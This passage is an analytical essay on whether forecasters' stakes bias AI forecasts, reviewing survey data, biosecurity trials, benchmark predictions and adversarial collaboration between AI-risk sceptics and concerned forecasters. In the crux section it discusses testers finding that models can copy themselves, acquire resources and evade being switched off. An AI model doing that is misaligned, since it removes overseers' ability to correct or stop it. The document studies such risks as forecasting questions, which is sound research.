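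Forecasting early automation might have helped Besiroglu and Erdil attract investors to Mechanize, their automation company, but that April they said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that they did not expect AI to be able to replace remote workers until about 2045 or later. Many campaigners with no company to promote expected it decades sooner. In a 2023 discussion, before Mechanize existed, Erdil gave a median of about 40 years for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs, while Kokotajlo gave four. Erdil's date had moved closer by 2025, but it was still so late that a wish to impress investors is a poor explanation for it.

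Anyone looking for a motive could find one for the late date too. Mechanize sells training tools, which customers will need for longer if AI still has a lot to learn, and the case for regulating the company is weaker if the danger is distant.

### The same suspicion applies to everyone

If a forecaster's motives can explain both an early date and a late one, they can't show which way the forecast is wrong. A critic can say that METR wants grants when it warns that a danger is near, or that it wants to keep its access to developers' models when it reports that a risk is very low. Either accusation might be right, but critics could have prepared both before METR published anything, so neither should change a reader's opinion of the result.

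The suspicion of bias applies equally to people who think the danger is distant. An academic who has argued for ten years that current methods can't produce dangerous AI would lose face if they did, and might find fault with every test that suggests dangerous AI has arrived. Developers want both to impress investors and to avoid regulation. Alexander argues in reply to Taylor that readers should not change their minds because of a story about bias that fits the other side just as well.

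The direction of funding bias can be hard to guess, as an example from medicine shows. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal experiments on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the studies without company funding. Perhaps academic scientists also have a stake, since striking results are easier to publish. Lowering the company-funded estimates to correct for the companies' motive would have widened the gap. Yet company-funded studies were more likely to favour the drug in their written conclusions (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 others).

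The objection has limits, since motives on both sides need not be equally strong, and AI developers have far more money than the groups that campaign against them. It also doesn't apply when someone gains from only one answer. In the forensic experiment, anyone who knew which side had hired an expert could have predicted which way the average score would move. The objection applies to AI because the same organisation often gains from both early and late dates, and outsiders can't see which gain matters more to it. Finding out which way AI forecasts have erred requires comparing them with what happened.

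## What the record of AI forecasts shows about bias

A gap between two groups' forecasts is weak evidence of bias, and an error in the direction of a forecaster's financial stake is better evidence. Suppose staff at AI developers expect a model to cross some threshold in 24 months, while academics expect it to take 48. The staff's shares might explain the gap, but so might inside knowledge or a selection effect. If the model crosses the threshold after 25 months, the staff were probably better informed. If it takes 46 months, their forecast was almost two years too early, which is an error in the direction that pleases investors.

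A single error of this kind is still weak evidence of bias. When AI improves faster than expected, everyone who named early dates looks like a better forecaster than everyone who named late ones, on every question at once. Two kinds of comparison help to separate bias from this effect. If groups with different stakes answer the same question, a surprise that affected them all equally cancels out when their errors are compared. And if one group answers several questions on which its stake would bias it in the same direction, a strong bias should produce errors in that direction each time.

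### Do interested groups forecast differently?

The largest source of comparable forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 who work in the AI industry and 68 economists. It compares each pair of these groups on every forecast that clearly implied faster or slower AI progress, for a total of 408 comparisons.

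Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 20. The extra 12 are weak evidence of real differences, because many of the comparisons used different dates or percentiles for the same question and so were not independent. The industry group did not stand out, as it should have if working in the industry strongly biased people's forecasts.

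But the industry group poorly represents people with a stake in a frontier developer, because only 20 of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If a stake had raised the forecasts of all 20 by 10 percentage points, the group's average would have risen by less than 3. Comparing those 20 directly with the 263 experts outside industry would not help much. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 30 points, roughly the spread on one of LEAP's mathematics questions, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 points. In the debating experiment, the two sides' beliefs differed by only 7 points.

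Employees of leading laboratories were also less likely to take part, making up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave these employees' responses extra weight, which corrects the problem only if the employees who responded hold similar views to those who didn't.

People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, were more likely to respond to the survey. They made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, under a broad definition that included anyone working mainly on AI safety. Reducing their weight to 14% made no meaningful difference to the results. The results should have changed if this group had forecast much faster progress than everyone else, although a moderate difference in a minority's forecasts may not show up in a median.

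A smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), did find a divide in interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research. The academics disagreed more among themselves, and several expected major obstacles.

The researchers' explanations covered knowledge, selection and incentives. One said that people inside the laboratories had seen earlier arguments against fast progress turn out to be false. Others said that "deep believers" tended to leave universities for the laboratories. Sceptics pointed out that laboratories answer to investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Academics have incentives too. One participant said that anyone who raised these scenarios in a university risked being "derided for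 being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding. The interviews come close to the survey of uncomfortable opinions that Alexander proposed. They suggest that academics feel pressure towards late dates, while company staff can discuss early ones freely.

The interviews are better evidence of the reasons for a divide than of its size. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. One researcher devised the categories alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the participants' positions into them. The four former company researchers had mixed views, but four are too few to show how giving up a stake affects forecasts, and sceptics may be more likely to leave.

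These findings don't necessarily conflict with LEAP's. Most of LEAP's questions were about measurable outcomes, such as benchmark scores and electricity use, whereas the interviews were about whether AI could improve itself with little human help. Groups may agree about the next few benchmark scores and still disagree about whether that progress will lead to AI that can improve itself.

Anthropic reported a much wider gap in October 2026, in *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded to its survey, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Staff with shares in the company gain if investors share their optimism, but the general public is the wrong comparison group for testing whether this biases their forecasts. LEAP's experts, most of whom don't work at a frontier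 developer, were also more optimistic about AI progress than the public. Their median forecast for the best AI score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, was 75%, compared with the public's 50%. So part of Anthropic's 52-point gap is probably the ordinary difference between people who follow AI closely and people who don't. Measuring that part would require a survey of similar researchers without shares.

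### Too late on a test, too high in the laboratory

Biosecurity experts have a clearer stake than most of LEAP's members, since alarm about AI brings their field money and attention. If this biases their forecasts, we would expect them to predict early dates and overestimate how much AI helps. Two sets of forecasts can be used to test this.

The first concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most thought this would happen after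 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts' dates were therefore more than five years too late, although they presumably had a stake in early ones. They also thought that reaching this level would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. An early date combined with that estimate would have made a frightening headline, so anybody who wanted attention had a good reason to give an early date. The generalist forecasters, who had no such reason, were wrong in the same direction. Both groups seem to have underestimated how fast the models were improving, and the error was so large that it would have hidden any modest bias towards alarm.

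The second set of forecasts concerned the laboratory trial with the reassuring result. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. About half of the participants had only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

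For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, before the results were known, what share of participants with and without AI would complete all three tasks. The table gives their median forecasts. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many times more likely success would be with AI.

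| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. This time the experts erred in the direction that suited their interests, but the other groups erred in the same direction. Even the superforecasters, who had the least to gain, expected AI to double the success rate.

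The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, mostly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. They expected nearly a third to complete all three tasks with only the internet. The improvement they expected from AI was the smallest in the table and may have been about right. Hong and colleagues later combined evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made novices 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.4.

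It is hard to see what stake would explain the virologists' error, since they gain little from the idea that a student can learn much of their trade in eight weeks. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. Forecasters may also have misjudged how quickly the success rate falls when people have to complete several tasks. Of the 77 novices with AI, 53 managed to grow the cells, but only four of those also completed the other two tasks.

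The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, in more than three-quarters of the samples. The ranking is therefore fairly likely, but one trial is weak evidence of who forecasts such things best.

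The forecasters' reaction to the result could also reveal bias, because motivated reasoners tend to find fault with unwelcome evidence. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 learned the result, saw each other's forecasts and re-estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 didn't change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems reasonable, since one trial of mid-2025 models is only weak evidence about the risk in 2028. But the published counts combine all three groups of forecasters, so they don't show whether the biosecurity experts were more reluctant to lower their estimates than the superforecasters.

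Experts with similar backgrounds underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Neither a strong bias towards alarm nor one towards reassurance explains both errors, because alarm would have produced an early date for the test and reassurance a low estimate for the trial. A better explanation is that the experts thought the test was harder for AI than it was and the laboratory work easier for people. A small bias is still possible, because errors of this size would hide it.

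The difference between the two results also matters to anyone setting a danger threshold. The novices with AI had models that could answer expert virology questions, but the models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think AI was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

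### When forecasters expect companies to hide bad news

Forecasters sometimes try to correct for other people's stakes. A survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 shows how this correction can go wrong. The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly its own readers and followers. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If worry about AI inflates forecasts of its abilities, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

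On the whole, the survey's forecasts weren't too high. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems. It was somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% against 81%), and too low for OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks (60% against 73%). The respondents also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $16 billion a year; the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

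The forecasters' clearest overestimate was of public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. This may have been wishful thinking by forecasters who worry about AI and want the public to worry too, though most probably just picked a round number.

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The median forecast for the best score was 62%, but the best score was actually 82%. A few dozen respondents explained their reasoning, and many of them thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks, which would invite scrutiny. The companies did have that incentive, but they reported high scores anyway.

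Something similar may have happened with the risk levels in OpenAI's safety framework. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from Medium to High during the year, and it did. They did better on cybersecurity and model autonomy, giving 60% and 65% to increases from Low to Medium that also happened. (OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, which left a fourth question without an answer.)

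Correcting for a company's motives can make a forecast score worse. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that a model will deserve the High rating, but only a 40% chance that the company will admit it if so. The forecaster therefore puts the chance of an announcement at 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%. If the company announces the rating, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 (0.7²), where lower is better. A forecaster who ignored the company's motive and said 75% would have scored 0.06.

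Suspicion of OpenAI was probably not the main reason for the error because, as Epoch AI points out, it would have lowered the forecasts for the other risk levels too. Many respondents doubted that models could create truly new biological threats. But a model could also reach the High level by helping people who have basic training, and they underestimated how much models could do that.

OpenAI's decision was also partly a precaution, so respondents forecasting it had to consider the company's reasons for caution as well as its reasons for silence. Someone who knows only that a company has a stake can easily misjudge both the direction and the size of the correction needed for its motives.

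Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Benchmark scores may not show which group is right about timelines. Ege Erdil of Mechanize and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much the scores reveal about useful work, so two people can agree about next year's scores and still differ by decades on when AI becomes dangerous.

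### The 2022 tournament

An older set of forecasts lets us compare forecasters' accuracy with their attitudes to risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament it held in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

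Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. On tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given chances of 9%, 7% and 20% to the scores that models later achieved, while specialists had given 21%, 25% and 44%. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

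On the climate questions, both groups instead overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the specialists were again further off.

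The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. Because AI advanced quickly and green technology did not, the specialists' forecasts were closer on AI but further off on green technology. The selection argument predicts this pattern, but a professional interest in the technology's success would also produce it. Two fields are limited evidence, but they suggest that the specialists' better record on AI may be partly due to a tendency to expect faster progress.

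The institute also found only near-zero correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. If either worried or complacent people generally distorted the evidence, that group should have forecast less accurately. But this is a weak test of bias about AI in particular, because the questions covered many subjects and most participants were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor specialists beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy scores could not show who was right about long-term risk. In a separate adversarial collaboration, 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to settle that question by other means.

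### Company leaders and the Millennium problems

Leaders of AI companies have a direct financial stake, and they name much earlier dates than most experts do. Murphy and colleagues report that these leaders forecast human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports LEAP members' forecasts, from April and May 2026, of when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Experts gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

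The two sets of dates are about two decades apart, although the leaders were often talking about something less demanding or less precise. It is too early to score the later dates, but forecasts on the mathematics question mentioned earlier can be checked much sooner.

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By July 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's experts gave a median chance of 10% that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027. They gave 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

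Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and would have the result within a year or a year and a half. Many of the LEAP experts with high forecasts cited this. Those with low forecasts generally ignored or dismissed it, and one wrote of "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". Another cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems.

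On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Hassabis's forecast was therefore about two months too early, and the first solution came from a rival. The president of the Clay Institute, who had no obvious commercial stake, was proved wrong within 15 months. Here too, anyone who discounted the company's forecast because of its motive would have been further from the truth.

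The experts' 10% may still score well. LEAP's question requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that somebody has found a solution, and agreement from a panel of mathematicians that AI's contribution was essential. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so it could not award this one before September 2028. Several forecasters cited this rule as a reason for their low forecasts in the early years. If the institute reports nothing by the end of 2027, the answer for that year will be no, and a forecast of 10% will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If it confirms the solution in time, the same forecast will score 0.81. Part of the gap between the experts and Hassabis was therefore about how fast the institute works rather than about AI.

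Other leaders have been too optimistic. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. The best score in 2025 on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, was 73%, so the leading model still failed more than a quarter of them. Musk and Hassabis both predicted too early, as would be expected if they wanted to impress investors, but Musk's forecast was much less accurate. Two well-known statements are too few to estimate how accurate leaders' forecasts usually are.

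The LEAP panel's short-term forecasts have tended to be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey about a benchmark of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One reader noted that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the jump was less solid than it looked, but the score still came about five years earlier than the median forecast.

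The same thing happened in the spring 2026 survey. METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

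LEAP's members have since come to expect faster progress. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose more. If the experts' higher ratings had come from professional self-interest, people without that interest would have had no particular reason to move towards them. Better information is a more natural explanation, although growing excitement about AI could have influenced both groups.

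### Errors by group and question

| Question | Group | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | Biology and biosecurity experts, generalist forecasters | After 2030 | By April 2025 | More than 5 years late |
| Novices with AI complete the core laboratory tasks | Superforecasters | 16% | 5.2% | 11 points too high |
| Same | Virologists | 40% | 5.2% | 35 points too high |
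| Novices with only the internet complete them | Virologists | 30% | 6.6% | 23 points too high |
| Best Cybench score in 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score in 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 81% | 7 points too high |
| OpenAI raises its biological and chemical risk level to High in 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 30% chance | It did | Chance too low |
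| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters in 2022 | 2.3% chance | Reached in July 2025 | Chance too low |
| Same | Specialists in 2022 | 8.6% chance | Reached in July 2025 | Chance too low |
| Best score on very hard programming problems | LEAP experts | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% around the start of 2026 | About 5 years late |
| AI helps to solve a Millennium problem | Hassabis | By mid-2026 | September 2026 | About 2 months early |
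| AI exceeds any single human's intelligence | Musk | Likely by the end of 2025 | It did not | Too early |

Most forecasts of AI test scores were too late or too low, whether or not the forecasters had an incentive to warn of danger. Every group overestimated how much practical help AI would give in the laboratory. The subject of a forecast predicts the direction of its error better than the forecaster's identity does. Forecasters' interests may still have added to each of these errors, but they don't seem to have been the main cause.

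The table contains little evidence about the people whose bias would matter most. Apart from the two company leaders' forecasts, it has no separate forecasts by employees of frontier developers, and no row compares developers' staff with campaigners on the same dangerous capability threshold. Forecasts of actual harm are even further from being resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters, who have less to gain from alarm, give a 70% chance.

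The missing test would resemble the studies of banks. Developers' staff, campaigners and comparable outsiders would all forecast when any model would cross the same threshold, and researchers would later check whether each group's errors favoured its own interests. Assuming the same spread of opinion as before, detecting a gap as small as the debaters' 7 points on a single question would take nearly 300 people in each group, though asking everyone many questions would reduce that number. To rule out the possibility that developers simply attract people who already hold different views, the researchers could also question doctoral students in AI every year and compare those who join a developer with those who stay in universities. If the forecasts of those who joined a developer changed after they received shares, and became less accurate in the direction that benefits shareholders, that would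 be much better evidence of bias than anything in the table.

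## Adversarial collaboration between forecasters who disagree

Developers, campaigners and academic sceptics mostly study the dangers of AI separately. Each group picks the tests it finds convincing, and its critics object once the results are out. In an *adversarial collaboration*, the opponents design the test together, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. They also agree beforehand on what would change their minds.

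### Kahneman's rules

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did most to promote the method, though others had tried it before him. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had obtained conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. In 1988 they ran joint experiments with a colleague, Edwin Locke, as mediator. They found that much of the conflict arose because Latham had explained the reasons for the goals when presenting them, while Erez had simply announced them.

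Kahneman published rules for adversarial collaboration in 2001 with Ralph Hertwig, his opponent in a dispute about errors in judging probabilities, and Barbara Mellers, their arbiter. Under these rules, a researcher who is tempted to write a critique instead invites the opponent to do a joint study. The two agree on the question and on an experiment whose results could count against either of them. Before seeing any data, each writes down which results would change their mind, at least a little, and how they would interpret a result they don't expect. The arbiter keeps these notes because people misremember what they predicted.

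The opponents then run the study. It is not expected to settle the matter, because whoever dislikes the result usually thinks of a new objection. Each side may therefore propose a follow-up. They publish whatever they find under all their names, with separate discussions if they still disagree. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other withdraws.

Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed at the end, and complete conversions seem to be rare. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third said that they or their opponents had changed their views, a quarter said they had not, and the rest gave a more complicated answer. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the results were better. These answers probably make the method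 look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

Opponents often learn that each was right under different conditions. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025), subtitled "The Answer Depends on the Question", describes two studies of 6,181 people in the United States. Rival researchers tested whether conservatives, extremists on the left and right, or no group in particular are slowest to change their beliefs when they see evidence.

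### What the method can and cannot block

Adversarial collaboration works best against bias in the choice of test, because each side has a reason to look for flaws that the other would overlook. A sceptic helping to design the chatbot experiments that 1a3orn criticised would almost certainly have asked for a group with only a search engine. If a campaigner had helped to design a developer's test, they would have asked for more attempts per task.

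Adversarial collaboration is only a partial defence against motivated reasoning. Someone who has written "a result above 50% would make me bring my date forward by a year" will find it awkward to dismiss the test as meaningless afterwards. But writing this down doesn't correct the original date, which may already be biased.

Adversarial collaboration does little to prevent strategic reporting. A forecaster who misstates a date can also misstate what would change their forecast, for example by promising to revise it sharply if something happens that they privately consider impossible. Adversarial collaboration also doesn't remove selection effects, because an organiser who wants a lively debate will choose participants with extreme views. Their average forecast is then weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

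The opponents also need opposing stakes, which people who disagree don't always have. A campaigner who wants donations and a company founder who wants investors may disagree about regulation while both benefit from forecasts that dangerous capabilities will arrive soon. Neither would have much reason to challenge a test that made models look more capable than they are.

### The 2023 project

The largest adversarial collaboration on AI risk followed the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists failed to persuade each other. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots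 of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, came from the tournament, where they had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and given good reasons. For the concerned side, the institute wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. It started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy staff, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

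Open Philanthropy also paid for the project. Participants received an hourly rate for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks, and some worked longer without pay. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. This was partly because the sceptics also read material on AI risk recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and could attend three question-and-answer sessions with experts on the subject. The concerned participants had no equivalent reading or sessions on the case for scepticism, so any bias in the design would have favoured their side.

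Every two weeks each participant had a video call with somebody from the other group, usually with a moderator. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their views on the larger dispute. Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas. The institute turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. Nearly all of these would have answers by 2030.

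| Median risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and prominent researchers and company leaders were warning about extinction. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

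The two groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause some very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed mostly about when AI would become dangerous and whether society would control it. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

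### How to rate a crux

A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who sees a 20% risk of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, the forecaster will raise the risk to 28%. If it doesn't, they will lower it to 15.7%. The expected change in belief, ignoring its direction, is

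0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 percentage points

The upward and downward changes have to balance. Weighted by their probabilities, 28% and 15.7% average 20%, the current forecast. Someone who expects their forecast to fall on average should lower it today.

Percentage points make every change by a sceptic look trivial, since a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% is only a tenth of a point. The institute therefore used logarithms. When a forecaster moves from probability *p* to probability *q*, the information gained is

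*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With logarithms to base 10, moving a forecast from 20% to 28% scores 0.0080, and moving it from 20% to 15.7% scores 0.0027. Weighting these scores by the probability of each update, 35% and 65%, gives an average of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217 on average, so the crux is about 2% as informative as that. This was typical of the concerned group's best questions. When each participant's own best question was used, the median was about 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

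A question can be informative to both sides without reducing their disagreement, so the institute also calculated how far each answer would narrow the gap between pairs of opponents. The best question overall was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. Counting two slightly different wordings, this question would narrow the gap more than any other for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. The table shows the pair with the median result, using the report's pseudonyms.

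| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The institute combined the two forecasts of the crux into a single probability of 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, one point less than today's gap. The disagreement shrinks by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure.

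Blake would barely move whatever the testers found, and Yael would move further from Blake if they found the abilities. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which the testers find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. It also depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the crux is. If both had given it a 31.5% chance, the expected gap would have been 22.7 points, the same as now, because each person's expected forecast equals their current one. A crux works best when one side expects it to happen, the other doesn't, and both agree on what it would mean.

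Many famous milestones make poor cruxes. One question was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving a Millennium Prize problem or one of a few other famous open problems in mathematics. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%, and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 appears to meet the condition. But the sceptics' median risk estimate was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. For the concerned, the figures were 20% and about 24%, so the breakthrough should have left them slightly less worried. Neither faster economic growth nor a legal requirement to test models would have changed the risk estimate of the median person in either group.

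These ratings rely on people knowing how they would react, and often they don't. Concerned participants generally expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts within weeks because policymakers were paying attention. The institute also asked how they would respond if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. Their median estimate of the risk in that event was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour.

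### Both sides depend on the tester

The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, but the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if testers had found the abilities described in the METR question. The concerned forecasters would have been reassured if several more years of testing had found nothing. Both sides were willing to be influenced by a third party's finding, but only if they trusted it.

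Either side could reject an unwelcome finding by pointing to the tester's dependence on donors or developers. In Blake and Yael's case, a negative finding matters more than a positive one because most of the expected agreement comes from it. If the tester missed the abilities because of weak elicitation, Yael would become less worried and the two would agree more, based on a mistaken result.

The project also gave its funder, Open Philanthropy, a role that Kahneman's rules would have given to a neutral arbiter. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, or a similar group, would decide which other testers counted as similar to METR. Another panel of Open Philanthropy staff, half of whom would work on global health, would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Nothing suggests the panels would have ruled unfairly, but the foundation spends heavily on AI risk, so people who think the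 risk is tiny might not have chosen it as a referee.

The wording also left room for dispute. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others for models built to run on specialised hardware, and would take a team of human engineers. One side could think a model had clearly qualified while the other waited for it to meet that criterion.

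### Why did almost nobody move?

Misunderstanding probably does not explain the disagreement between the groups. At the end of the project, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. Most participants were satisfied with their opponents, though three of the 11 in the concerned group were not.

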